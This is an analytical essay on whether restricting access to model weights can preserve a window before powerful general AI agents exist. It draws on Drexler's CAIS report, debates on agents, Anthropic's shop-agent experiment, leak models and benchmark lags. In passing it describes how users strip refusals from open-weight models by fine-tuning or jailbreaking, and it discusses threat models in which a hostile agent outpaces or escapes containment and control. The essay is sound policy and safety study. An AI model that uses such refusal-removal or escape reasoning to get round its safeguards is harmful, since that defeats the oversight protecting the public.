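# Open-weight models, leaks and distillation: can restricted access preserve a period of bounded AI services only?

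## What a services-only window is and what could end it

An AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and change the model. Whether to publish is a standing dispute in AI policy, partly because the choice affects how long one group of developers can stay ahead of everyone else.

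In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become extremely capable as a collection of bounded services before anyone built a general autonomous agent of similar power. He thought society could use this head start to prepare its defences. Drexler finished the report before language models became the main line of AI development. Companies now publish strong models within months of the best closed ones, and rivals can steal a closed model or train on its outputs. Any of these could shorten the head start or prevent it.

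### Services and agents

An *AI service* delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. That is, near enough, the wording of LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on a forum that has debated Drexler's report at length. (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for a range of services that approaches every task people want done.)

Drexler's favourite example was translation, where a system takes in text, produces text in another language, and is then finished. In a talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) described such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. A better translator would know more, such as chemistry for a chemistry textbook or human motives for a novel, and might come to know more about the world than any person does. It would still do nothing between texts, and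 a developer who trained it for both quality and efficiency would push it to use its computation for translating.

An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a simple one in 2025 in *Project Vend*. The company and its partner Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They instructed the model to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Without being given a list of steps, the model picked the goods, looked for suppliers, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers.

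It did much of this badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the system only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. Despite these mistakes, the system was still an agent, because it chose its own means and, unlike the translator, had no point at which its task was finished.

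Some real systems are both agents and services. Drexler granted in the talk that "agent" has no sharp definition, and was inclined to use the word for any system that plans, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed toward goals. A self-driving car fits that description, but it is also a service because its task ends with the trip. Drexler's model therefore included task-bound agents as products among other products. Drexler's concern was the *AGI agent* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a system with general abilities and open-ended goals.

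Drexler expected services first because AI research breaks down into many narrow technical tasks. Automating those tasks speeds up the whole field without any general agent, and techniques that could build such an agent could more easily build a wide range of services, including the service of developing new ones. An AGI agent would then offer customers little they could not already get. Drexler proposed that defenders use the interval before such agents exist to run exercises pitting AI-designed attacks against AI-designed defences, deploy security systems with far larger resources than any attacker, and watch for physical threats. The plan relies on building these defences while no hostile agent of similar strength exists to interfere. But Drexler's report also accepts that comprehensive services could build AGI agents on request unless someone imposed constraints, and that the capacity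 to do AI research would probably spread widely. The interval would therefore end once anyone with the means chose to have such an agent built.

### Three claims of different strength

A *services-only window* is a period in which powerful bounded AI services exist but agents of comparable power do not. A single such agent ends the window, whether it is run by a criminal or by a company with strict access rules.

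A *threshold window* is a weaker condition. Agents exist, but nobody outside a restricted group has one above a stated level of capability, such as the level needed to break into well-defended networks unaided. A *standing lead* is weaker still. Outsiders have agents of every kind, and the condition requires only that defenders always have systems some months ahead in capability.

Suppose the restricted group first has an agent of capability c at time T(c), and the first outsider has one at T(c) + L(c). The threshold window for capability c then lasts L(c) and cannot reopen once it closes. A standing lead exists as long as L(c) stays above zero for each new level of capability. That lead is useful only if L(c) also exceeds D, the time defenders need to turn a stronger model into repaired software or whatever else the threat calls for. If outsiders trail by nine months, defenders who need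 six months for repairs finish three months before outsiders reach the same capability, but defenders who need fifteen finish six months after.

Researchers usually measure something close to L(c), the *lag* between a closed model reaching some level and a downloadable model reaching it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put this lag at less than a year in its November 2025 update. If the lag is the same for agents as for general ability, a threshold window lasts months. The lag does not affect a services-only window, which depends on the distance between services and agents at the frontier. That window would close on the day a leading company built the agent, even if open-weight models trailed by a decade.

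### What a developer can do after release

A *closed model* stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers send it prompts and receive answers through an interface. The developer can log these exchanges, screen them with a classifier (a second model that looks for dangerous content), ban customers, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards around half of the time. But these attackers get only some answers, not the model itself, so the developer can still fix the weakness they used.

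With an *open-weight model*, that control ends at the download, because the user then has the complete file and needs no further contact with the developer. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that a person who runs the model on private hardware can switch off any output filter, and that nobody else, including the developer, can see the prompts. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the model has been trained to refuse certain requests. Users can remove those refusals by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples they choose, or evade them by *jailbreaking*, which means wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse.

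*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, lists both weaknesses and adds that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. A developer can delete the original file and publish a safer successor, but existing copies still work and can be copied again, and the developer has no way to reach them on users' machines. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) news item about the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, released on 3 February, points out that this makes misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace.

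Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the US government can still restrict open-weight models. Bad actors have to find the weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, or rent servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of these companies. The article says a banned model would go underground, where ordinary firms and users would avoid it. It acknowledges that this argument does not extend to facilities and companies outside US jurisdiction.

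This seems right about casual users and new downloads, and such a ban might well slow the spread of a dangerous model. But it would not stop an actor who already has the file and owns the hardware, and one such actor is enough to end a threshold window.

### How outsiders get there

In an open release, the developer chooses to make a model available to every outsider at once. In a *weight leak*, an outsider obtains a closed model's parameters against the developer's wishes, through theft, an insider or the breach of a limited release. The outsider then has the original model rather than an imitation, so the lag for that model shrinks to the time the theft took. The copy may stay with one thief, but if it appears on a public site, the consequences are the same as those of an open release, including that the model can't be recalled.

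In *distillation*, an outsider without access to a closed model's weights sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model gains part of the stronger model's skill. In *independent replication*, a second developer trains an equally capable model with its own data, chips and staff.

Restricted access hinders distillation most, because a rival cannot collect answers from a model it cannot query. It should help somewhat against leaks if fewer partners hold copies. It does almost nothing against replication, apart from denying the rival whatever it would have learnt by using the model. The threshold window could therefore close even if a company guarded its own weights perfectly, because another company, perhaps in another country, could reach the same level and choose open release. L(c) is the shortest of the delays along all the routes,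 and any single developer controls only some of those delays.

### From answering questions to running a shop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. If a user asks how to restock a shop, it writes some advice and stops. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it act on such advice. The software gives the model a goal, a description of the tools it may use and any notes from earlier steps. The model outputs a request, such as a web search for a wholesaler. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished or a person intervenes.

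Anthropic's scaffold for the office shop gave the model a web search tool, a messaging channel to customers, a way to change prices at the checkout, and an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking people to restock the shelves. It also included a place to keep notes, because the full history of the business would not have fitted into the amount of text the model can process at once. Anthropic attributed many of the first month's mistakes to the scaffold being too limited.

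For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added customer-tracking software, a proper web browser and a display of what each item had cost, and it made the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them. *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up from that December, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic had also moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scaffold. A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds, and Anthropic suspected that the business recovered in spite of it.

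Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, objected that Drexler had neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Drexler's report had given Barnett the impression of a world in which companies train a separate model from scratch for each task. A translator built that way could never run a shop, whatever software surrounded it. A foundation model can do either job, depending on its instructions and scaffold. So a developer that publishes weights but holds back its agent product has held back rather little, because the scaffold is code that outsiders can write themselves. How much they can do with it depends on how well the model keeps to a task over many steps.

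### Agents are already on sale

Closed developers have also built agents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both began selling coding agents in 2025, and the essay *What will be left for us to work on?* attributes most of language models' influence on work to such products. By December 2025, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper had branches in San Francisco, New York and London, and the company had given Wall Street Journal reporters a version to try to break.

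The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 treated agents as a major focus of development. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the agents of last winter had completed a variety of software engineering tasks with limited human oversight, but could not yet do the long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs.

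On a fair reading of Drexler's 2019 report, a coding agent is a service because it finishes its assignment and stops. But a services-only window that relies on this is fragile, because only instructions and permissions keep the agent bounded, and whoever operates it can change both. Anthropic withheld a payment tool from its AI shopkeeper so that a person had to approve each purchase, but another operator could add one in an afternoon.

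The strict services-only window is gone at today's levels of capability, and access rules cannot bring it back, because the companies that would enforce them sell agents themselves. The window could still open at a higher level if models gave superhuman answers to bounded questions well before they could follow a plan for weeks. The shop is slight evidence that such a gap can exist, because Anthropic thought the first model was very intelligent, yet it could not keep its prices above cost. The evidence that the gap would last is weaker still, since newer models and a better scaffold had narrowed it by the end of the same year. The threshold window and the standing lead do not need such a gap, because both allow for agents from the start.

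## Theory: where a period without agents would come from

Drexler's argument for a period without agents concerned systems far more capable than a model that runs an office shop, so the agents now on sale do not refute it. But companies have been so quick to build agents at the present level of capability that it is less clear what would sustain such a period at a higher level.

### Unopposed preparation

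Drexler sets out the plan in section 32 of the 2019 report. It concerns "superintelligent-level" systems, meaning systems that far outperform people at whatever task they do. The plan has four premises: (1) AI services at that level can exist before AGI agents do; (2) defenders can use those services to strengthen security; (3) if nobody opposes the defenders while they prepare, their defences can become very strong; and (4) defences that strong can contain a superintelligent agent, even one whose goals conflict with human values.

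Drexler's "unopposed preparation" would take a great deal of work. In simulated contests between AI-designed attacks and AI-designed defences, he would give the attackers an advantage in quality and the defenders whatever advantage in quantity they need to win by an ample margin. Somebody would then have to build the defences at that size. Surveillance would have to put a reliable upper limit on the physical force that any untrusted group could muster. On hacking, Drexler points out that some working operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, although these proofs do not cover the programs people run on those systems. Section 32 does not estimate how long this would take, but it looks like years of work.

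Drexler thinks the work would help because power is relative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) Drexler was partly answering, used "superpower" for an ability in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. In section 31 Drexler replies that an AI system could be enormously capable by present standards and still have no superpower if other systems were comparable. So an agent that might be decisive in an unprepared world would be one strong actor among many if it arrived late in a well-defended one.

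All of this assumes a period in which services exist but agents don't. The premise that services *can* come before agents doesn't determine the length of that period, which could be anything from a week to a decade. The period could result from a lack of demand for agents, a shortage of people able to build them, or the difficulty of building them.

### Demand for agents

Drexler had been given two reasons to think AGI agents inevitable. The first was that self-improving AI would turn into an agent almost by itself. He replies that AI research consists of many separate technical tasks, each of which can be automated. The second was that agents would be too useful to resist. In Section 12 of the report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", he answers that people value an AI system for what it delivers, such as a car journey, a spacecraft design or a proof, and that armies and companies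 compete over the same kind of results. A full range of services would include one that coordinates all the others behind a single interface, so a customer could have a general assistant without an agent that pursues open-ended goals of its own.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern disputes the economic case for "tool AIs", which only classify, predict or advise, while a person approves and carries out every action. Gwern argues that agents will by definition be better at acting than such tools, so people who use agents will have an economic advantage. For example, a trading firm whose staff must approve each order will lose business to one whose system places orders immediately.

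*Tools want to become agents* makes a shorter argument that does not depend on market pressure. Someone asks a planning AI for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they control. They also control the AI, which may be their most effective resource, so the best plan is likely to give it a job beyond planning. Despite the title, the argument does not require the AI to want anything, because a plan that uses the AI achieves more with the same money, energy and influence.

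Neither argument shows a demand for the AGI agent that worried Drexler. A system that trades all day under a fixed loss limit is an agent in Gwern's sense, but Drexler could still count it as a task-bound product. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, described how a company might move from task-bound products to the kind of agent Drexler worried about. Once a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Its narrow systems then merge into one that both decides and acts, and the owners may well give it an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

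Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had studied Drexler's report closely, replied to Ngo that people would probably keep control of important decisions for a long time. Shah compared this to driving with a map application, where the driver nearly always follows the directions but checks that they don't lead onto a closed road. The check takes little time because the AI has done most of the thinking. Ngo replied that such a person acts as a board of directors, ready to stop the AI, while the AI does the chief executive's job. Ngo seems right for the purposes of the window, because although a human veto may well make the system safer, an outsider who obtains the model can run it without the veto.

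Ngo also doubted that separate services could compete with unified systems, because many tasks do not split cleanly. To write the comments, for example, Ngo had to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas and continually revise it, and it is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, and if many services need the same faculties, a developer would save effort by merging them. Ngo concluded that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with an agent.

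Shah replied that a system can have broad understanding and still perform a bounded task, as translation shows, and that a system overseeing other services could itself consist of bounded services. The two agreed that much depends on how far complex tasks can be broken down. Large language models have since supported Ngo's view on the merging of faculties, as Barnett's objection about foundation models suggests, though companies still sell the merged model for thousands of bounded tasks.

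Ngo expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But in Ngo's alternative to Drexler's model, services spread through industry without becoming comprehensive, while research on agents continues and eventually overtakes them. Defenders might then face an agent before they had the services to stop it.

Drexler conceded much of this in 2019. In Section 12, he grants that scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition will encourage people to build AGI agents, and he expects AGI "unless actively prevented", because advanced services would lower the barriers to building it. In Section 14, he adds that such services could also empower people who already intend harm. He singles out agents that people build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, as a particularly difficult problem. Such a goal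 would attract someone who wants an income without supervising anything.

Section 12 is therefore a reasonable argument that most customers would not need an AGI agent. But a period without agents requires everyone able to build one to refrain, which is a much stronger condition. The market already favours less general agents. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page written to accompany a book on AI risk, explains that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want it. When RAND, the policy research organisation, modelled the economics of a "Tool World" and an "Agent World", it described the Tool World as the result of restricting AI to assistive tools. It seems right to think of a services-only period the same way, as something that somebody has to impose if people want agents.

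### Many builders or one leader

Section 33, "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", makes such a period look hard to impose. A box is a sealed environment in which researchers would confine a dangerous AI. Drexler expects more AI capability outside any such box than inside it, because many groups do AI research with many techniques, and anyone who has a piece of AI software can train and run it any number of times. Drexler warns that without constraints on the whole system, people will be able to build AI that is radically unsafe or serves abhorrent purposes.

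Sections 32 and 33 can both be true, because section 32 requires that nobody builds the agent during the interval, while section 33 says only that many people could. But the more people who could build it, the less likely it is that all of them hold back. Suppose 1,000 groups have the means, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of building such an agent in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. With only ten such groups, it is about 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how strongly section 32 depends on the number of capable groups, which should be large if section 33 is right.

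Authorities could try to stop the builders. Shah suggested to Ngo that, given a long enough delay, people could use AI services to set up worldwide systems that control any new AGI, much as governments control most people now. Ngo thought this would take very powerful services and very good global coordination, and considered each unlikely. Shah put the chance of something along those lines at perhaps 5 per cent, and called the number completely made up. A larger problem is that such a control system is a big part of what defenders were supposed to build during the interval, so they can't also rely on it to create the interval.

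Drexler also suggests in Section 33 that defenders could use other AI systems to keep a threatening one under control. If many systems of similar strength exist, their operators can set some to check, criticise or compete with others. This may work, but it is a way to live with hostile agents and gives no reason to think that defenders could prepare unopposed.

In Section 34, Drexler takes no firm position on whether AI research will stay spread out. He notes that very fast progress, driven by tools that each group keeps to itself, could instead open wide gaps between groups and concentrate strong capabilities in one leader. That would reduce the number of possible builders in the calculation above from 1,000 to a handful. A leader far enough ahead could also spend years preparing defences while rivals lacked the means to build a comparable agent.

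This would support the argument in section 32, but the leader would also have to refrain from building the agent, which it would be better placed to build than anyone else. It would also need the rest of the world to accept what it was doing, or at least tolerate it. Drexler objects to plans in which a benevolent AGI agent takes control of the world, partly because powerful actors would see the attempt coming and act first. Rivals could react in the same way to a single company or state that installed surveillance and defences everywhere.

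The leader's advantage also depends on keeping its tools to itself. A leak gives rivals the tools, and a rival that trains on the leader's outputs gains some of the tools' value. Section 34 can therefore save section 32's argument only if restricted access already works, so it gives little reason to expect that restricted access will work.

### How hard an agent would be to assemble

Wide access to services would matter less if turning them into an agent took years. In the discussion under Shah's 2019 LessWrong summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, questioned whether it would take that long. He did not see why there would be a period of unopposed preparation. Once services were good enough, he argued, somebody could combine several into an AGI or use them to design one, so superintelligent services and superintelligent agents would arrive at nearly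 the same time.

Shah was mostly explaining Drexler's position, and first answered that nobody would need to do this because services could perform any task an AGI could. Shah did not believe this part and expected unified agents to work better. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would strongly motivate many people. Shah thought Drexler would deny that a hastily built AGI could take over, because it would be little more capable than the services around it. Shah also suggested that Drexler was writing here about accidents with AGI and had set deliberate misuse aside.

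Dai did not think this fitted section 32. Dai reasoned that if an AGI were hardly stronger than everyone else's services, police and armed forces with the same services could deal with it, and Drexler would not need a special defence programme. Dai concluded that Drexler must have expected a delay. The best explanation Dai could find was a remark in section 12 that AGI was widely thought to need conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services would grow out of existing methods.

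Shah then gave his own reason for the delay, which was that all the techniques of the time produced systems that optimise over a bounded stretch of time, and it was quite unclear how to get long-term planning out of them. Dai answered that it was equally unclear how to get many other things that comprehensive services would need, so there was no reason to expect long-term planning to come last. Shah suspected that it was harder in some more fundamental way, partly because machine learning was very good at learning tasks and bad at explicit reasoning, but he could not fully explain why. Dai asked whether they could call this an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed that it was an important crux, and that the arguments were not strong enough for everyone to accept Drexler's position.

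Shah pointed Dai to several sections of the report that seemed relevant, including section 13, where Drexler argues that packing every ability into one autonomous agent makes the engineering more complex. Dai replied that most of these sections showed only that AGI would not come *earlier* than comprehensive services, which is no evidence that it would come later. Dai also proposed simply connecting a service that makes plans to one that executes them, then connecting that to the internet so that it could call on other services, and asked where the additional complexity was.

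Shah's last answer was that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent. Shah understood the term to mean one integrated system that developers have optimised as a whole towards a long-term goal, and whose plans nobody can inspect. In Dai's assembly, the goal depends on the user's request, and a person can read the plan before the second service carries it out. Shah admitted that this did not clearly solve any major problem.

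The difference would matter a good deal to a careful operator. But Dai had already described a careless one, who wants an AGI quickly, removes the part of the planner that writes for human readers, and has it produce plans for a machine to execute directly. Someone with hostile aims would do the same. The defences in section 32 have to stop whatever such a person assembles, whether or not it meets Drexler's definition.

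Dai's recipe now closely resembles an ordinary scaffold, like the one around Anthropic's AI shopkeeper. The shopkeeper's first month suggests that Shah had a point about long-term planning, but its later improvement did not require a new kind of AI.

In the same LessWrong discussion, Peter McCluskey reread section 27 and concluded that Drexler expected senior decision makers to have services that could plan on a large scale, and that they would probably keep others from using them. He noted that this relied on fairly responsible organisations developing such services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI. He found that plausible but thought it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. Dai also worried that in a world of AI services it would be hard to limit access to the basic services from which people build the others, and Shah knew of nobody who disputed that.

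McCluskey was somewhat reassured by the examples available at the time. A self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover do not sound dangerous, even in combination. Language models offer much less reassurance because the same model can draft both a letter and a plan. A developer therefore cannot publish the model for writing letters and keep its planning ability as a separate, restricted product. Refusal training would not remain effective once the weights were public.

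Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and thought that its model of AI as a growing set of services still fitted events quite well. But language models were far from anything he had anticipated, since a single technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He judged that this weakened section 13's argument from complexity significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to reach than the report had suggested. He still assigned a lower value to AGI agents, but their development seemed likely. Language models could also play the part of a dangerous agent if prompted to, or help people seeking power.

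Drexler's review skipped sections 26 to 37 as too broad or outside its focus, so it did not cover what became of unopposed preparation. Still, the consequence seems fairly clear. Of Drexler's reasons to expect a gap between services and agents, only the difficulty of building an agent did not depend on anyone's restraint, and language models have weakened that reason most.

### A formula for the window

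A simple formula shows what is left when that gap shrinks. Let t_S be the month in which closed models can supply the defensive services that defenders need, and t_A the month in which closed models can support the agent that defenders fear. L is the lag until outsiders can download a model as capable as the one that appeared at t_A. Finally, d is the further time an outsider needs to turn those weights into a working agent, by writing a scaffold, removing refusals and perhaps training the model further. Defenders can start at t_S, and outsiders have the agent at t_A + L + d, so the time available for preparation is

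W = (t_A − t_S) + L + d

If closed models can supply the services in month 0 and support the agent in month 12, and if L is eight months and d is two, W is 22 months. This assumes that the companies with early access neither misuse their agents nor lose control of them, and it ignores theft for now.

Drexler's interval is the term t_A − t_S. If one general model supplies both the services and the agent, then t_A = t_S and the term is zero. The whole plan then depends on L + d, the lag plus the time outsiders take to build the scaffold. That sum is ten months in the example, or eight if outsiders can build the scaffold almost at once. The size of d depends on how well downloadable models keep to long tasks, which only tests can settle.

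Even with a single model, t_A and t_S need not be exactly equal. Finding a flaw in a program is a bounded task with one answer, whereas breaking into a network and staying there takes a long chain of decisions. If models become excellent at finding flaws well before they can manage such intrusions, defenders gain the time in between. But the term can also be negative. An attacker may need only one flaw while a defender must find nearly all of them, so adequate defence could require a stronger model than the attack does. If that stronger model comes four months after the one that can attack, the lag is eight months and d is near zero, defenders have about four months.

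L does not lengthen a strict services-only window, because the window ends when the closed developer builds its own agent. The window can last at most t_A − t_S plus the time that developer takes to build the agent.

For a threshold window, W must still exceed D, the time defenders need. Eight months may be enough to repair a good deal of important software, but it is very unlikely to be enough to build the worldwide physical defences that Drexler described. A window that depends on the lag alone could therefore support only a much more modest plan.

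### Adding leaks

A thief can end the window before any open-weight model catches up. Suppose leaks happen at a constant rate λ per month, so that λ = 0.02 means roughly a 2 per cent chance in any month. The chance that no leak has happened by month t is e^(−λt). Adding up this chance over the whole window gives the window's expected length:

∫₀^W e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λW))/λ

If t_A = t_S, L is eight months and d is near zero, then W = 8 and a thief could use the stolen model immediately. The expected window is then about 7.4 months at λ = 0.02 and about 5.5 months at λ = 0.10. Both rates are illustrative and not based on a count of real leaks. The table also includes λ = 0.06, the combined rate if three companies each hold a comparable model and each independently loses it at a rate of 0.02.

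| Leak rate per month (illustrative) | Expected window if W = 8 months | Expected window if W = 24 months | Chance of no leak in the first 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.4 months | 19.1 months | 89% |
| 0.06 | 6.4 months | 12.7 months | 70% |
| 0.10 | 5.5 months | 9.1 months | 55% |

The expected length of the period can mislead defenders who need a fixed amount of time. If they need six months, a drop in the expected length from 7.4 to 5.5 months lowers their chance of finishing before a leak from 89 to 55 per cent. Completing only five months of the work may also be worth little if the repairs were to be installed in the sixth.

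Leaks also limit how much a longer lag can extend the window. However large W becomes, the expected window cannot exceed 1/λ, which is 50 months at a leak rate of 0.02 per month and ten months at 0.10. At the higher rate, a policy that tripled the lag from eight months to 24 would add less than four months to the expected window. Governments that slow open releases to lengthen the window would therefore also have to consider the security of closed weights.

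If Drexler's gap exists, the formula changes slightly. A model stolen before t_A is too weak for the agent, and any thief still needs the time d to build it. The leak rate therefore shortens only the lag, and the expected window becomes (t_A − t_S) + (1 − e^(−λL))/λ + d. In the earlier example, a leak rate of 0.10 reduces the window from 22 months to about 19.5. Theft would thus leave a period largely intact if it came from the difficulty of building agents, but a period that comes from the lag is exposed to theft from the first day.

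A constant rate is a simplification. The rate would probably rise as more partners held copies and as the model became more valuable to thieves. A careful thief would also keep the theft secret, so defenders might keep following a schedule that had already failed.

### When outsiders already have agents

Once the threshold window for a capability has closed, a standing lead still gives defenders another chance with each new closed model. They have L + d months to find and fix the weaknesses that model could exploit. If a model leaks, they lose the rest of its lead, but the next model restores the lead unless the thief has used the stolen model to catch up permanently.

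This ability to recover matters because the chance of at least one early leak grows with each new model. Suppose that defenders need six months for each of five successive models. At a leak rate of 0.02, the chance that none of the five leaks before its repairs are finished is about 55 per cent. At 0.10 it is about 5 per cent. Even at the lower rate, a plan that a single early leak would ruin looks too risky to rely on over several years, but a plan that can withstand an occasional bad half-year might still work.

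A standing lead also fits section 33 better than unopposed preparation does, because it allows for capable AI ending up in many hands. It relies on Drexler's point in section 31 that an agent's power depends on its surroundings. An outsider's agent is much less dangerous if defenders have spent the past year fixing the flaws it can exploit.

But hostile groups can now use their own agents to attack repairs in progress, or to go after the closed weights, which would raise λ. If AI progress speeds up, an eight-month lead covers a larger difference in capability, which helps when one AI system is defending against another. It does not help a hospital that needs a year to replace its old equipment, because the hospital's D stays at twelve months however good the defenders' model is.

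## Benchmark studies: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers have measured the lag L far more often than any other term in the formula for the window. They compare the dates on which closed and open-weight models reach similar scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Their results for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Defenders who need six months for repairs would finish about four months late if the lag is two months, and about four months early if it is ten. Much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers calculate the lag.

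### How to compute a lag

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. On several benchmarks, o1-preview passed scores that no earlier model had reached. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which passed several of the same scores. The lag for those scores was therefore 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

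The same calculation works for any score on any benchmark. A researcher can set a threshold at every five percentage points and measure the time between the first closed model passing each one and the first open-weight model doing so. The result is L(c), with the benchmark score used as a proxy for the capability c.

On a graph of capability over time, closed and open-weight models form two rising lines. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, and the vertical distance is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given day. Defenders need to know the lag because it is how long they have before open-weight models match the best closed model.

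It is hard to decide when one model has caught up with another. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, also measured how long DeepSeek took to match o1-preview, but used an average over several benchmarks of that period. On that average, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025. That was 8.5 months after o1-preview, about twice the lag that the simple calculation gives for the same two companies and closed model.

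### Three, four or six months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published two general estimates of the gap. Both use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

In October 2025 Epoch reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in capability scores was seven points, with an interval from zero to 14. The gap varied a good deal over the period. Until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Epoch rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

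Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2026 and found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was eight points (interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month lag and the eight-point gap seem inconsistent. Epoch's table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of February 2025, a score of 142, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, a score of 159. Scores therefore rose by about 15 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes 6.4 months.

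Epoch's rule for ties explains this. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 months that the points imply.

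Kimi K2.6 illustrates how much this rule matters. The Chinese company Moonshot published it on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so on a strict count K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Gemini 3 Pro and December's GPT-5.2 models all score within three points of K2.6. If K2.6 ties with all of them in the recalculations, no closed model is clearly ahead until February 2026, and the lag falls to about two and a half months.

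Six months is the better single guess at how far open-weight models lag closed ones. A cautious defender might prefer four months, which is closer to what the evidence can establish with confidence, because the open-weight model may be as good as the closed one that scores slightly higher.

The October study was lenient in the same way. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Epoch's two figures for the average gap, 3.5 months and seven points, are even harder to reconcile. The frontier rose by about ten points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so a seven-point gap would correspond to a lag of over eight months. Counting near-equal scores as ties probably explains much of the difference. Epoch also averaged the months over all the scores that both open and closed models had reached, but averaged the points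 over dates, and these averages need not match.

Epoch described the May lag as slightly larger than the October one. The extra month is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the May estimate of four months lies well inside the October interval and Epoch had switched from averaging over scores to averaging over days.

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This figure often appears in the same debates, but it measures the gap between countries rather than between open and closed models. It includes closed Chinese models and leaves out Meta's Llama models, which were the leading open-weight models for part of that time. The national gap can be wide even while an American company is publishing strong weights.

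### Release day and the days after

The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looked back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. The scores came from the Progress Index, a scale that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October to compare models over several years.

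Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops. Raschka's 64 days is therefore a low point, whereas Epoch's May average also includes the days between releases.

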